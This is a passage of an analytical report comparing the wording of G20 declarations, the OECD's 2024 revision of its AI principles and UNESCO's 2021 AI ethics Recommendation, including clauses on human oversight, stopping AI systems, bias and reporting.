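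Two years later, the G20 (2025) declaration from Johannesburg kept the list and added data governance to it. It dropped "pro-innovation" from the AI section, although it still refers to the term indirectly by recalling the New Delhi and Rio commitments. It also dropped "international governance for AI", which leaders had promised to discuss further in New Delhi. In Johannesburg they instead promised discussions to unlock AI's potential, share its benefits and mitigate its risks. They recognised the UN's role in AI cooperation and devoted much of the passage to development, with support for African computing power, training and data. The declaration is somewhat firmer on oversight and development than the 2023 text, and vaguer about international rules.

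The United States did not attend the Johannesburg summit, according to IISD's *G20 Leaders Push Solidarity, Equality, Sustainability for Inclusive Growth* (2025). Free Press Journal's *G20 Summit 2025* (2025) reported that those present adopted the declaration by consensus "despite US attempts to stop it". The declaration is still the latest leaders' text, so the G20's current wording on human oversight lacks the backing of the country where several leading AI developers are based. The next summit is due in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026).

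The United States holds the presidency for 2026, and its influence shows in the G20 (2026) ministers' statement from Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Before the meeting, Stan reported, a White House official said the United States would ask members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, while Canada wanted a balance between innovation and public trust and safety. The ministers called on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty", while "allowing for engagement in international discussions". They mentioned respect for "fundamental freedoms" and privacy, but not human rights or human oversight. The word "safety" appears once, in a passage on comparing test data between trading partners. The ministers affirmed that consumers will decide which AI models best meet their needs "through free market competition".

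Ministers' statements differ in kind from leaders' declarations, so the fairest comparison is with the ministers' statement from Tsukuba. There, ministers committed themselves to a human-centred approach "guided by the G20 AI Principles". In Chapel Hill, they "acknowledge the G20's previous work on AI", including the principles. The United States did not introduce the weaker verb, since a G20 task force under South Africa's presidency had also "acknowledged" the principles in 2025. The change is clearer in what the ministers supported instead. G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), adopted at the same meeting, lists 24 aims and never mentions AI by name. Ministers aim to rely on existing rules, limit new ones to gaps, and consider "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption". For example, a regulator thinking of holding back a diagnostic tool would take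 into account the patients who go without it.

In 2019 the G20 supported principles about rights, safety and accountability, and only took note of advice that governments adapt their rules "to encourage innovation and competition". In 2026 its ministers supported a set of principles built on that advice and acknowledged the earlier ones. No one has repealed or amended the 2019 annex, but it now has lower priority.

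Published accounts of Chapel Hill both overstate and understate its limits on new regulation. The Nippon.com headline *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* goes further than the text, because ministers asked for narrow new rules and updates to old ones, not fewer rules overall. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) summarises the Carolina Principles as a call for research, commercialisation and "trusted technology adoption", and omits the limits on new regulation.

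It is also unclear how many G20 members agreed. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reported a consensus of "the Group of 20 nations", and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, spoke of "a historic moment of unity". But both Chapel Hill texts are in the name of the "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill", and neither lists them. Stan reported that, the day before the meeting ended, the Chinese embassy had not said whether China would attend. The Tsukuba ministers, by contrast, wrote that their meeting "gathered all G20 members".

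## What did the OECD's 2024 revision strengthen, and what did it soften?

The OECD edited all five of its principles in May 2024, while the G20 left its 2019 annex unchanged. Most of the edits are additions, covering misuse, false information, intellectual property and, for the first time, the possibility that someone will have to stop an AI system. The softened passages are harder to notice because some leave out who is responsible, others add qualifiers, and the one on bias adds a single adjective.

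The OECD report sent to ministers before the adoption gives the official reasons for the edits. The committee that wrote the report had also proposed the edits, so it was arguing for its own draft. The table compares the old wording with the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which ministers adopted on 3 May, and includes the committee's reasons.

| Principle and subject | 2019 wording | 2024 wording | Reason in the report to ministers |
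|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, heading | "Human-centred values and fairness" | Now lists the rule of law, human rights, democratic values, fairness and privacy | The heading should match the text, and generative AI threatens privacy |
| 1.2, false information | Nothing | AI actors should address "misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI" | Synthetic content is increasingly convincing |
| 1.2, safeguards | "capacity for human determination" | "capacity for human agency and oversight", including against misuse | Explains the addition of misuse but not the new phrase |
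| 1.4, level of risk | No "unreasonable safety risk" | No "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" | None |
| 1.4, stopping a system | Nothing | Systems can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" | Discussion of humans losing control of AI |
| 1.4, information integrity | Nothing | Mechanisms to "bolster information integrity", "where technically feasible" | False content can harm democratic processes |
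| 1.5, traceability and risk management | Under 1.4 | Under 1.5 | Both apply to all the principles |
| 1.5, bias | "bias" | "harmful bias" | Only some bias needs addressing |
| 1.5, other risks | Privacy, digital security and safety | Adds human rights, labour rights and intellectual property | Generative AI has made intellectual property a far bigger concern |
| 1.5, company conduct | Nothing | AI actors should "adopt responsible business conduct" | Companies will need to work with their suppliers and users |

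### The override clause

The 2019 principles did not call for any means of stopping an AI system. The 2024 revision added a clause to principle 1.4 saying that "mechanisms should be in place, as appropriate", to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks "undue harm" or shows "undesired behaviour". These conditions are fairly broad, since the harm need not have happened yet and undesired behaviour counts even if nobody gets hurt. The word "safely" is useful too, because abruptly switching off a system that helps to run a power grid could be more dangerous than leaving it on.

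However, the clause does not specify who should provide the mechanism. Suppose a hospital ranks emergency patients with a tool that a software company built on another firm's model, and the tool starts to rank urgent cases too low. The hospital can stop using the tool, but it probably needs the software company to repair it, and only the model's developer can withdraw the model. Elsewhere, the Recommendation calls on all AI actors to implement the principles "according to their respective roles", and principle 1.5 makes AI actors accountable for respecting the other four. All three organizations therefore have some responsibility, but each can argue that one of the others should have provided the mechanism.

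None of the three paragraphs in the revised safety principle, "Robustness, security and safety", mentions AI actors. In 2019, two of the principle's three paragraphs set out what "AI actors should" do, one on traceability and the other on risk management. The OECD moved both to principle 1.5.

"As appropriate" is a more serious qualifier than "as needed", because it applies to whether there should be a mechanism at all, not only to its use. In its report, the committee had suggested a reference to mechanisms that would allow people to stop or repair systems "as needed", without "as appropriate" or "safely". The committee was describing the edit in general terms, so the difference does not prove that governments added a qualifier at the last minute. But ministers who read only the report would have expected a slightly firmer clause than the one they adopted.

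Summaries of the clause also make it sound firmer. In the background note printed with the current text, the OECD describes systems that people can override, repair or retire "safely by human interaction", but the words "by human interaction" are not in the clause. An online summary, *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation*, uses "robust mechanisms and safeguards" and "human intervention" to describe principle 1.4, but neither phrase is in the clause.

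Without the missing words, a company could meet the clause with a second AI system that monitors the first and shuts it down. That would be sensible in some settings, since an automatic cut-out can react faster than a person. But someone who relied on the background note would think governments had asked for a person to control the shutdown. The closest support for that reading is in principle 1.2, which mentions human oversight only as an example of a safeguard.

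The clause is also evidence that these texts influence each other. The committee justified it by the "potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems", which it called a key topic at the Bletchley summit of November 2023 and at the summits then planned in Korea and France. The Bletchley summit had therefore helped to change the older OECD text within six months. As far as the report shows, the OECD took a concern from the summit but no particular phrase.

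This explanation conflicts with a post on the OECD's own blog about the revision. According to the post, the principles address "tangible AI risks" in areas such as cybersecurity, misuse and privacy "rather than hypothetical scenarios", which the OECD studies separately. In 2024 many people would have considered loss of control hypothetical. The drafters avoided this problem by not mentioning loss of control in the clause, so the clause applies equally to a city council that has to withdraw faulty benefits software. But because they kept the clause general, they asked nothing extra of the companies whose systems would be hardest to stop.

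Even so, the override clause strengthens the safety principle. It did not replace any earlier duty, and a regulator or customer can now cite it to a supplier that has no plan for withdrawing its product. Its main weakness is that it requires only the ability to intervene. A company that could have stopped a dangerous system but chose not to would still have met the clause, though it may well have failed in its duty to manage risk under principle 1.5.

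### Human determination and human oversight

The 2019 text gave "capacity for human determination" as an example of a safeguard for human rights. It did not define the phrase, which most naturally means that a person makes the decision or can take it back from the system. Oversight can be much looser. If a benefits office lets software decide claims, human determination suggests that a caseworker can decide any claim afresh, whereas a manager who only checks the error rate once a month could call that oversight.

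The word "agency" in the new phrase may preserve part of the old meaning, if it refers to people's ability to make their own choices. Oversight also covers problems that a caseworker handling one file would miss, such as a slow rise in wrongly refused claims. The edit's grade is therefore mixed, because the new wording is broader but makes it less clear that a person decides the individual case. In both versions the phrase follows "such as", so an AI actor could choose a different safeguard.

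The committee never explained what was wrong with "human determination". It recommended "human agency and oversight" in a paragraph about misuse, then left the phrase out of its summary of the changes to principle 1.2. The OECD's background note also omits the change from its list of updates, although Giardini and Fritz noticed it on the day of adoption. The drafters may have wanted the more common term. G20 leaders had called for "appropriate human oversight" in New Delhi eight months earlier, but nothing in the report suggests that the OECD took the phrase from them.

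The new wording on misuse is a clearer gain. The safety principle already covered "foreseeable use or misuse", and still does. Revised principle 1.2 adds that AI actors should have safeguards against risks from uses outside a system's intended purpose and from intentional or unintentional misuse, and it doesn't limit these to foreseeable risks. The committee had in mind systems that people adapt for new tasks, criminals who use AI for cyberattacks or disinformation, and human error. For example, a company that sells voice-cloning software for audiobooks should now consider fraudsters who use it to imitate a customer's relatives. The duty falls explicitly on AI actors, and the qualifiers about context and the state of the art are essentially those of 2019.

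The revised text covers false information twice, more strongly in principle 1.2 than in principle 1.4. Under 1.2, AI actors should address it while respecting freedom of expression. Under 1.4, "mechanisms" should be in place to protect the integrity of information, but only "where technically feasible", and the text does not specify whose mechanisms. The wording in 1.2 is also riskier for free speech, because a government could cite it when pressing a platform to remove lawful criticism. This is presumably why the drafters protected expression in both places.

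The committee justified the new wording partly by citing adherents' priorities. It reported that "most Adherents" saw threats to cybersecurity and disinformation as the main risks of advanced AI. But only seven respondents had answered that question, according to the note under the committee's chart, and there were 46 adherents at the time. Disinformation was a reasonable concern in early 2024, but the survey is weak evidence that adherents in general wanted it in the principles.

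### What moved to accountability

The revision made the sentence on traceability slightly stronger by moving it, almost unchanged, from principle 1.4 to principle 1.5. The sentence begins "To this end", which in 2019 referred to the previous sentence, about systems being robust, secure and safe. Those words now refer to a sentence that makes AI actors accountable for the proper functioning of their systems and for following all the other principles. An employer that screens job applicants with AI therefore has a reason to keep records that would reveal discrimination, as well as records that would reveal a malfunction. The committee wanted this effect, arguing that traceability and risk management "apply across all value-based Principles".

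An edit to the principles can also distort later measurements. Giardini and Fritz had matched 74 types of requirement in national AI rules to the OECD principles, and they repeated the exercise after the revision. The share that came under accountability rose by 8 percentage points to 32%, and by 16 points in Canada and the United States, though no country had changed its law. The OECD had changed which heading some requirements belonged under, so anyone who compares national rules with the principles over time has to use the same version of the principles throughout.

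The 2024 revision kept the verb and qualifiers in the duty to manage risk, and the duty still falls on AI actors. They should now manage risk on an "ongoing" basis instead of a "continuous" one, which makes no obvious practical difference. The revision also added intellectual property and labour rights to the list of risks, though labour rights were already among the values in principle 1.2. Adding intellectual property shifts the principle's focus as much as it strengthens it, because it mainly helps rights holders, such as a novelist whose books a company used to train a model, while most of the text is about people on whom AI systems are used.

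The new list of risks is rather clumsily drafted. The 2019 version listed safety as a separate risk, but the 2024 version includes it as an example under "human rights including safety, security, and privacy". A robot that wrecks a factory without injuring anyone has caused a safety problem but has not obviously violated a human right. AI actors should manage that risk anyway, because the list begins with "risks include" and is therefore open-ended.

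"Responsible business conduct" is the OECD's term for companies looking for and dealing with the harm that they and their business partners cause. Under the revised principle, AI actors should adopt it, including, "as appropriate", by co-operating with suppliers, users and others. The committee gave hardware providers, investors, rights holders and research institutions as examples of these others. The Recommendation does not define the term, so companies have to look elsewhere for its meaning.

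The OECD has since published guidance that supplies much of the missing detail. According to OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that lobbied over the text for two years, the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* applies the OECD's existing six steps of due diligence to AI. The steps in the OECD's general guidance for companies run from adopting a policy, through finding and dealing with harm, to reporting publicly and providing a remedy. The AI guidance is for three groups: suppliers of money, hardware, data and code; companies that design, develop or deploy AI; and users such as banks, hospitals and universities. These groups closely match the parties listed in principle 1.5. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system can therefore no longer plausibly assume that responsible conduct is only the seller's job.

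OECD Watch was nonetheless disappointed that the guidance does not list the wide range of harms AI can do to human rights, workers and the environment, or give developed examples of them, and that it leaves out repressive governments that might misuse AI. If so, the guidance helps more with procedure than with deciding what counts as harm, and it leaves the meaning of "undue harm" and "harmful bias" largely open. The OECD plans to publish online examples for particular risks and users, which could narrow the gap. At its June 2026 ministerial meeting, it also presented an AI Policy Toolkit, which *Advancing International Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (OECD, 2026) describes as an aid to "trusted, interoperable AI governance". The toolkit is for making policy and does not interpret these clauses.

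### The criticism from CAIDP

CAIDP, which had urged the G20 to implement its principles, objected to the OECD's revision on the day ministers adopted it. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, cites a LinkedIn post in which CAIDP criticized the update for weakening the language on the right to contest adverse decisions and the fight against algorithmic bias. CAIDP does not seem to have pursued the matter formally, since its list of statements includes comments to the OECD on AI risks from October 2024 but none on the revision. The group was not hostile to the OECD's work in general, and its representative Marc Rotenberg sat on the steering group of an OECD expert group that year.

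The complaint about contesting decisions is largely correct, since the clause on challenge in principle 1.3 no longer mentions a plain explanation. Calling either version a "right" overstates it, though, because the OECD said only what AI actors should provide. The committee wanted to separate the groups of people who need information, but that does not answer the complaint, because the drafters could have done so and still kept the explanation in that clause.

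The complaint about bias concerns the added word "harmful". Under the 2019 wording, AI actors should manage risks "including privacy, digital security, safety and bias". The 2024 revision changed "bias" to "harmful bias". Suppose a recruitment tool gives lower scores to applicants from certain neighbourhoods. The employer could previously treat this as a bias to be dealt with. It can now ask first whether the bias does any harm, and in practice the employer or its supplier will decide. Harm of this kind is often hard to see from inside one company, because rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected.

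The OECD can fairly reply that engineers use "bias" for any systematic tilt in a system's results, including deliberate ones. A cancer screening tool may be set to flag doubtful scans, so that it raises too many alarms but misses few tumours, and nobody would want a hospital to remove that bias. The committee explained that it meant bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination, or that reinforces stereotypes and inequalities. That reading is broad and would probably cover the recruitment tool. The 2019 text arguably excluded harmless bias already, because it listed bias as a risk.

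There would be little to complain about if the committee's explanation were part of the Recommendation, but ministers adopted "harmful" without it. The word added a limit to principle 1.5 where there had been none, while in principle 2.1, which says governments should consider supporting open datasets, it replaced "inappropriate" before "bias". The drafters also moved "non-discrimination and equality" from the middle of the list of values in principle 1.2 to the front, which makes it more prominent without adding to what anyone is expected to do.

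Judging by the wording alone, CAIDP is also right about bias, but the loss is small and the OECD gave a respectable reason for it. The change to principle 1.3 is more serious because it removed something specific that a person could have asked for.

Sharma focuses more on wording that the OECD left unchanged. Under the principles, AI systems should "function appropriately", and AI actors are accountable for their "proper functioning". Sharma argues that these phrases give critics grounds to oppose AI systems that can never do what their makers claim, such as software meant to read emotions or detect criminality from faces. Sharma would like the principles to go further and explicitly call for "no-go" decisions, meaning decisions not to deploy a system at all. The override clause is only a partial answer, because it provides for stopping a system that misbehaves but not for keeping a system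 off the market because it cannot work.

### Up to ten years between reports

The 2024 revision replaced the 2019 requirement to report "regularly" with a limit of ten years between reports, which allows long gaps. The next report is due by May 2029, and the committee could then wait until 2039 to deliver another. The reports must now also cover the "dissemination and continued relevance" of the text.

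Ten years is a very long time between reports on AI. The OECD had to replace its original definition of an AI system after four and a half years. The committee quoted the old reporting duty in its report to ministers but gave no reason for the new interval, which may just be standard wording for OECD Recommendations. In the background note to the current text, the OECD still describes the reports as due "regularly thereafter" and does not mention the ten-year interval.

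Adherents had asked for something closer to the opposite in their answers to the committee's questionnaire. Some recommended new mechanisms for monitoring and reporting on implementation, including benchmarks, and others stressed regular reviews because the technology was changing so fast. The committee recorded both suggestions in the OECD report, but neither became part of the revised instruction.

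The OECD has done more than its instructions require. Between 2019 and 2024 the committee approved two extra reports on implementation, in 2021 and 2023, besides its regular survey of national policies. It was also developing an index of national AI policies and trends. That index now exists, and according to the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page it "assesses countries' progress in implementing" the Recommendation. Citizens could learn more from the index than from a report every ten years, but the revised text does not require the OECD to maintain it.

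The usefulness of these reports depends on what they measure as well as how often they appear. In the 2024 report, the committee concluded for each of the five principles that "evidence indicates progress by Adherents". The evidence was mostly a list of laws, guidelines and projects, such as Canada's impact assessments for automated decisions and new rules in several countries for self-driving cars. The committee did not identify any adherent that had fallen short on principles 1.2, 1.4 or 1.5. If a 2029 report follows the same method, it will show which governments have adopted policies on stopping dangerous systems, but it will not test whether anyone could stop such a system in practice.

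## How did negotiation between governments alter UNESCO's draft?

Independent experts drafted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2020, and governments changed it a good deal over the next nine months through comments and negotiation. The changes softened its status, its follow-up and its language about rights. They also made many clauses firmer and added one against social scoring and mass surveillance. The OECD principles have no such clause, even after their 2024 revision.

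### From 24 experts to 102 governments

UNESCO appointed 24 experts, balanced across world regions, in March 2020. They worked online because of the pandemic and finished the *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020) by 15 May. Consultations over the summer produced more than 50,000 comments, and on 7 September the experts issued a revised text, the *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Forty-eight member states and two observers sent written comments on it, and UNESCO's staff spent January and February 2021 working these into a new draft.

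Governments negotiated the draft online in two formal sessions, in late April and late June 2021. The rapporteur, Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, describes the negotiation in UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). The April session covered only a very small part of the text. The chair, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, then held informal consultations, in which 130 experts from 70 countries spent more than 40 hours on over 300 amendments. The June session approved most of the results paragraph by paragraph.

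Al Mulla's rules favoured the existing draft. Delegates could discuss only amendments that mattered greatly to their country, were substantive and preserved "the effectiveness of this non-binding instrument". Delegations that missed the deadline could not add amendments, though any delegation that lost an argument could ask Geingos to record its objection.

UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which governments approved on 25 June, is substantially the same as the text they adopted in November. The preamble, values and principles differ only in copy-editing. Japan's communications ministry reported in *UNESCOのAI倫理勧告* (2022), a briefing on the Recommendation, that Russia, China and others raised further technical amendments at the General Conference, but that members adopted the text without substantive change.

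The table compares the September 2020 draft with the June 2021 text. The last column shows whom Geingos identifies as the source of each change.

| Subject | September 2020 | June 2021 | Grade | Who asked for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request that states apply the text | No mention of choice | Adds "on a voluntary basis" | Weaker | Russia |
| Decisions based on algorithms | People have "the right to be aware" | People "should be fully informed" and able to seek a review | Mixed | "Some Member States" objected to calling it a right; no source for the review |
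| Monitoring of AI systems | By governments, companies, "independent civil society" and others | By "relevant stakeholders as appropriate" | Weaker | Not stated |
| Efforts against bias | "all efforts" | "all reasonable efforts", but against more kinds of bias | Mixed | Not stated |
| Remedy for discrimination | "a possibility to have a remedy" | "Effective remedy should be available" | Stronger | Not stated |
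| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Nothing | AI systems "should not be used" for either | Stronger | Not stated |
| Final human determination | For life and death decisions | Also for decisions that are "irreversible or difficult to reverse" | Stronger | Not stated |
| Handing decisions to AI | Humans keep ultimate responsibility | Adds that, "as a rule", life and death decisions should stay with humans | Slightly stronger | Not stated |
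| Safety and security risks | "should be avoided" | Also "addressed, prevented and eliminated" | Stronger | Not stated |
| Accountability | Oversight, impact assessment and due diligence | Adds audit and protection for whistle-blowers | Stronger | Not stated; Russia and Iran recorded a concern |

When Geingos gives no source for a change, it may have come from a government's written comments, from UNESCO's staff or from the negotiation. The written comments might show where many of these changes came from, but she does not reproduce them.

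### What became weaker

Russia proposed the words "on a voluntary basis". Several governments thought the phrase was redundant, but everyone accepted it. It did not change the Recommendation's legal force, but it appears in the sentence that asks states to apply the text, so a ministry that has not applied the text can quote it in its defence.

Adding "voluntary" also helped delegates who wanted to keep other passages strong. According to Geingos, negotiators agreed not to weaken the next paragraph, on the role of companies, "too much", partly because they had just made this concession. They still weakened it somewhat. In the experts' draft, states should "ensure assumption of responsibilities" by companies and others, whereas in the final text states should "engage" them so that they "play their respective roles".

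Negotiation weakened the provisions on follow-up more seriously. The experts had suggested that UNESCO publish "a comparative index" of AI ethics policies, which would have shown the public which governments lagged behind. The June text omits the index, and Geingos does not mention its removal. The experts also wrote that states "should establish" mechanisms to monitor and evaluate their policies, which the June text changed to "may wish to consider". States still have a general duty to monitor their own policies "credibly and transparently", but that puts less pressure on them than a published comparison with other countries would.

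UNESCO now offers only "interested" states help with assessing their readiness for AI. Russia wanted this help to be given only on request and argued that evaluation was not UNESCO's job. Many delegations disagreed and said that "interested" was clear enough.

The experts had also listed independent civil society among those who should monitor AI systems, but the new version does not name it. A campaign group that wanted to examine a city's software for detecting benefit fraud could have cited the experts' list. Now the city can reply that the group is not a "relevant" stakeholder or that monitoring is not "appropriate" in this case. The new version adds the word "thorough" before "monitoring", but this does little to make up for the loss. The rewording probably dates from April or earlier, because the informal consultations began at paragraph 26 and Geingos does not list paragraph 12 among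 those left open in April.

Two smaller edits show what governments most wanted to protect. In the September text, states and everyone else "must respect, promote and protect" the Recommendation's principles, but by June "must" had become "should". In the paragraph on data, the change went the other way. The experts wrote that international law and sovereignty "should be respected", and in the final text international law and "national sovereignty" "must be respected". Governments kept "must" in some other places, including the paragraph on human rights.

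Governments also dropped a request that states develop "an international legal framework" for cooperation on AI, with special attention to poorer countries. The request was vague, but it could have led to binding rules.

Negotiation also made the link to the OECD harder to see. The experts' preamble had named the OECD Recommendation and the G20 AI Principles among existing frameworks. Delegates wanted to avoid long lists that would be incomplete or soon out of date, so they moved these references to an annex of the rapporteur's report. Iran wanted to delete them altogether.

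The change from "all efforts" to "all reasonable efforts" against bias matters less than it seems, because no company could make every possible effort. In the same sentence, "biases based on identity prejudice" became "discriminatory or biased applications and outcomes". A recruitment tool that marks down applicants with career gaps may disadvantage mothers even if nobody is prejudiced against them. The new wording clearly covers such a tool, which the old wording arguably did not.

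### The right to be aware

The experts' clause on algorithmic decisions gave people a "right to be aware" of them and allowed people to "require or request" an explanation. Some governments wanted to use the word "right" only for rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. Delegates agreed to remove the word from this clause and from references to access to information, but they kept privacy as a right. Britain and Singapore accepted this but would have preferred the Universal Declaration's narrower wording on privacy, which protects people against "arbitrary interference".

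Without the word "right", the clause describes what companies and public bodies ought to do rather than something a person can claim. The revised clause also gives people only "the opportunity to request" an explanation, where the draft let them "require" one.

However, the June text offers people more in practice. They should be told that AI was used even when it only "informed" an official's decision. They should also have access to the reasons for any decision that affects their rights and freedoms, and be able to put their case to a designated member of staff "able to review and correct the decision". If a council refused a tenant housing support after software rated the application as low priority, the experts' draft would give the tenant a right to know about the software and to ask how it worked. Under the final text, the tenant should also be able to reach someone with the power to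 reverse the refusal. Most people in that position would probably prefer the final text, provided that the council follows it.

The clause on chatbots and robots changed in much the same way. The experts had asked states to protect users' "right" to easily identify whether they are dealing with a living being or an AI system. The final text drops "right" but adds that users should be able to refuse the interaction and ask for a human.

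In defending established rights, delegates also insisted on the primacy of human rights law, which human rights campaigners welcomed. In April 2021, Global Partners Digital (GPD), a group that followed the negotiation closely, criticised UNESCO for choosing an "ethical" approach over one based on human rights. GPD's *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021) explains that a separate ethical framework could suggest that human rights law was inadequate and open the way to weaker standards. Some governments had a similar worry, and delegates removed the experts' statement that ethical principles could give guidance where legal norms were unclear or "not yet in place".

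In August, GPD (2021) listed this change among the improvements in its second post, which covered the final text. The post did not mention that governments had also removed the right to be aware, or that they had made both changes to keep the text consistent with existing human rights law.

GPD's other main complaint in April was that the draft contained around 100 policy recommendations in no order of priority, so important ones on human oversight were hard to find among advice about museums and training for artists. The governments did little about this. The text they approved has 141 numbered paragraphs, the same number as the experts' draft, and still encourages museums to use AI.

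### Surveillance, scoring and final decisions

The new sentence on surveillance is unusually direct: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." Social scoring generally means rating people on their behaviour and treating them better or worse as a result. The sentence has no "as appropriate" or "where feasible", but it does not specify who is responsible for following it, and the Recommendation defines neither term. A police force that scans every face in a railway station for a few dozen suspects could argue that this is a targeted search, not mass surveillance.

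The clause attracted a lot of attention, but its origin is unclear. Geingos does not mention it. GPD's August post suggests that it was added late, since the group was pleased that the text "now" referred to such systems.

Published accounts disagree about how much the clause means. GPD describes the Recommendation as calling for the "prohibition" of these systems, which is slightly stronger than "should not be used". Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* calls it the first time in an international forum that China "has agreed to end" pervasive AI surveillance, though it adds that the text is voluntary. China joined a consensus on how AI should be used, without agreeing to dismantle any system. The Japanese ministry's summary of the principles omits the clause. Its entry on proportionality, the principle to which the clause belongs, mentions only risk assessment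 and the prevention of harm.

The June text does use the word "prohibit" in another clause, which says that public authorities should assess the AI systems they use or plan to use and prohibit any that would violate the state's human rights obligations. The experts had asked for the assessment but had not specified what should happen if a system failed it. This clause may be more useful than the one on surveillance because it specifies who should act and when. Its weakness is that the authority that wants the system also carries out the assessment.

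The changes on human decisions are easier to date. In April, GPD quoted the draft then entering negotiation, which still limited "final human determination" to life and death decisions. GPD called this limit "very narrow" and wanted the clause to cover other decisions that seriously affect human rights, such as criminal sentences. By the end of June the clause also covered decisions "understood to have an impact that is irreversible or difficult to reverse", so governments must have agreed on the extension during the negotiation.

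The provision is substantial. It probably covers a prison sentence, since the lost years can't be returned, and it could cover a deportation or the removal of a child from its parents. The main uncertainty is the word "understood", because the text does not specify whose understanding counts. An agency could say it had thought a decision would be easy to reverse on appeal.

In August, GPD still found the language on oversight too weak. It wanted human determination and oversight wherever an AI decision could have legal effects or serious implications for human rights. That would include a refused work permit, which has legal effects even though an appeal might reverse it. GPD's criticism is fair but incomplete, because it quotes only the other new sentence, "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems", and does not mention the extension to irreversible decisions.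 This omission makes the negotiation look less productive than it was.

The sentence GPD quoted is the less important of the two. The experts had already called for final human determination in life and death decisions, without qualification. "As a rule" allows exceptions, perhaps for systems that have to act faster than a person can, such as a car's emergency brakes. A government that wants an exception could also cite the phrase against the firmer clause. The Japanese ministry's summary leaves out "as a rule", which makes the sentence absolute. Even with the qualifier, UNESCO's wording is stricter than the OECD's, in which human oversight is only an example of a safeguard.

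The experts wrote that it "must always be possible" to attribute responsibility for an AI system to a person or legal entity, but they did not assign anyone to ensure this. In the final text, "Member States should ensure" that it is possible. "Should" is weaker than "must", but the clause is not necessarily weaker overall, because it now makes governments responsible for carrying it out.

### Safety and accountability

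UNESCO's final wording on safety is very ambitious. "Unwanted harms" and vulnerabilities to attack should be "prevented and eliminated" throughout an AI system's life, whereas under the OECD principles, systems should not pose "unreasonable" safety or security risks. No hospital can eliminate every possible error from a diagnostic tool, and the UNESCO sentence does not specify who is responsible for doing so. Companies and regulators will probably treat it as an aspiration, and may take it less seriously than a more modest duty.

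A new sentence on testing is more practical because it specifies who should act, when, and for which systems. Under it, AI actors should test systems that may put human rights at risk before releasing them, "in real-world conditions if needed". It does not state who decides whether a system poses such a risk. The September draft had nothing so specific about testing before release.

Audit and whistle-blower protection strengthen the accountability paragraph, which already called for traceability. Employees are often the only people outside management who know that a company has ignored a failed test, so protecting them could make the other safeguards work better. According to Geingos, delegates agreed to "retain" the phrase on whistle-blowers, which suggests it was in the draft before the informal consultations began. Russia and Iran asked her to record that their laws made no such distinction,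 so the provision would be meaningless in their countries.

Some neighbouring clauses gained qualifiers. States should now introduce liability rules only "where necessary". The draft called for public authorities' impact assessments to be open to the public. The final text extends this to companies' assessments, but only "where appropriate", a phrase a company could cite to protect trade secrets.

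### Did the wide membership weaken the words?

Many political scientists expect agreements to become shallower as more governments join, because the least willing must also accept the terms. In a 1996 article, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom defined an agreement's depth as how far it makes governments depart from what they would otherwise have done, which is now the usual measure. They argued that governments often comply with agreements because little is required of them.

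This is a poor predictor of UNESCO's wording. UNESCO's members, including China, Russia and Iran, adopted a text that is firmer on prohibited uses and human decisions than both the experts' own draft and the principles of the much smaller OECD.

Russia and Iran objected more often than any other governments, according to Geingos's report, and they usually lost. The only Russian proposal she records as accepted is the phrase "on a voluntary basis". Delegates rejected the two countries' joint requests to mention domestic legislation in the paragraph on open data and to delete the "precedence" of human rights over local customs. Iran obtained several additions, mostly in the preamble, where it helped to secure references to the UN Charter, multilateralism and the right to development. Governments that lost generally had their objections recorded and let the text go through, so those least willing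 to accept the text did not decide its wording.

Nor did these governments always want less. Russia, for example, argued for naming minority languages in the paragraph on teaching materials.

Michael Gilligan gave another reason in a 2004 reply to the theory. He argued that the trade-off depends on assuming that every member has to adopt the same level of policy. If members can adopt different levels, a reluctant newcomer need not hold back the others. UNESCO's Recommendation allows this because states apply it voluntarily and in line with their own constitutional practice. Norway, for example, could ban social scoring without waiting for other states.

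The theory is more accurate about what the text obliges governments to do. Delegates rejected the amendment on domestic legislation partly because the Recommendation was non-binding anyway, and they gave a similar reason for keeping the paragraph on companies fairly strong. Firm wording was evidently easier to accept when nobody could enforce it. The governments were more careful about follow-up, which could have embarrassed them even without legal force. UNESCO's members approved a text that no longer included the proposed index, whereas the OECD has since built an index of national AI policies. The wide membership may have led to less scrutiny of governments, though the wording stayed largely intact.

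This single case, however, is limited evidence of how the number of governments affects a text. The starting point was a draft by independent experts, so ten governments might have cut the index just as quickly as 102 did. A wide membership also includes ambitious governments. GPD noted that the clause on social scoring and surveillance matched efforts in the European Union to ban AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk. European delegates may have brought that position with them, although the rapporteur's report does not show it. The United States, which would have had a large influence on any agreement on AI, attended only as an observer. The negotiation may also have been less broad than the figure of 102 suggests, because experts from only 70 countries took part in the informal consultations that settled most of the wording.

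## What changed when the G7 wrote a code for AI developers?

The G7's 2023 texts for developers of advanced AI are much more specific about safety than the OECD principles, but they contain very little for people who are refused a loan or a job by someone using AI.

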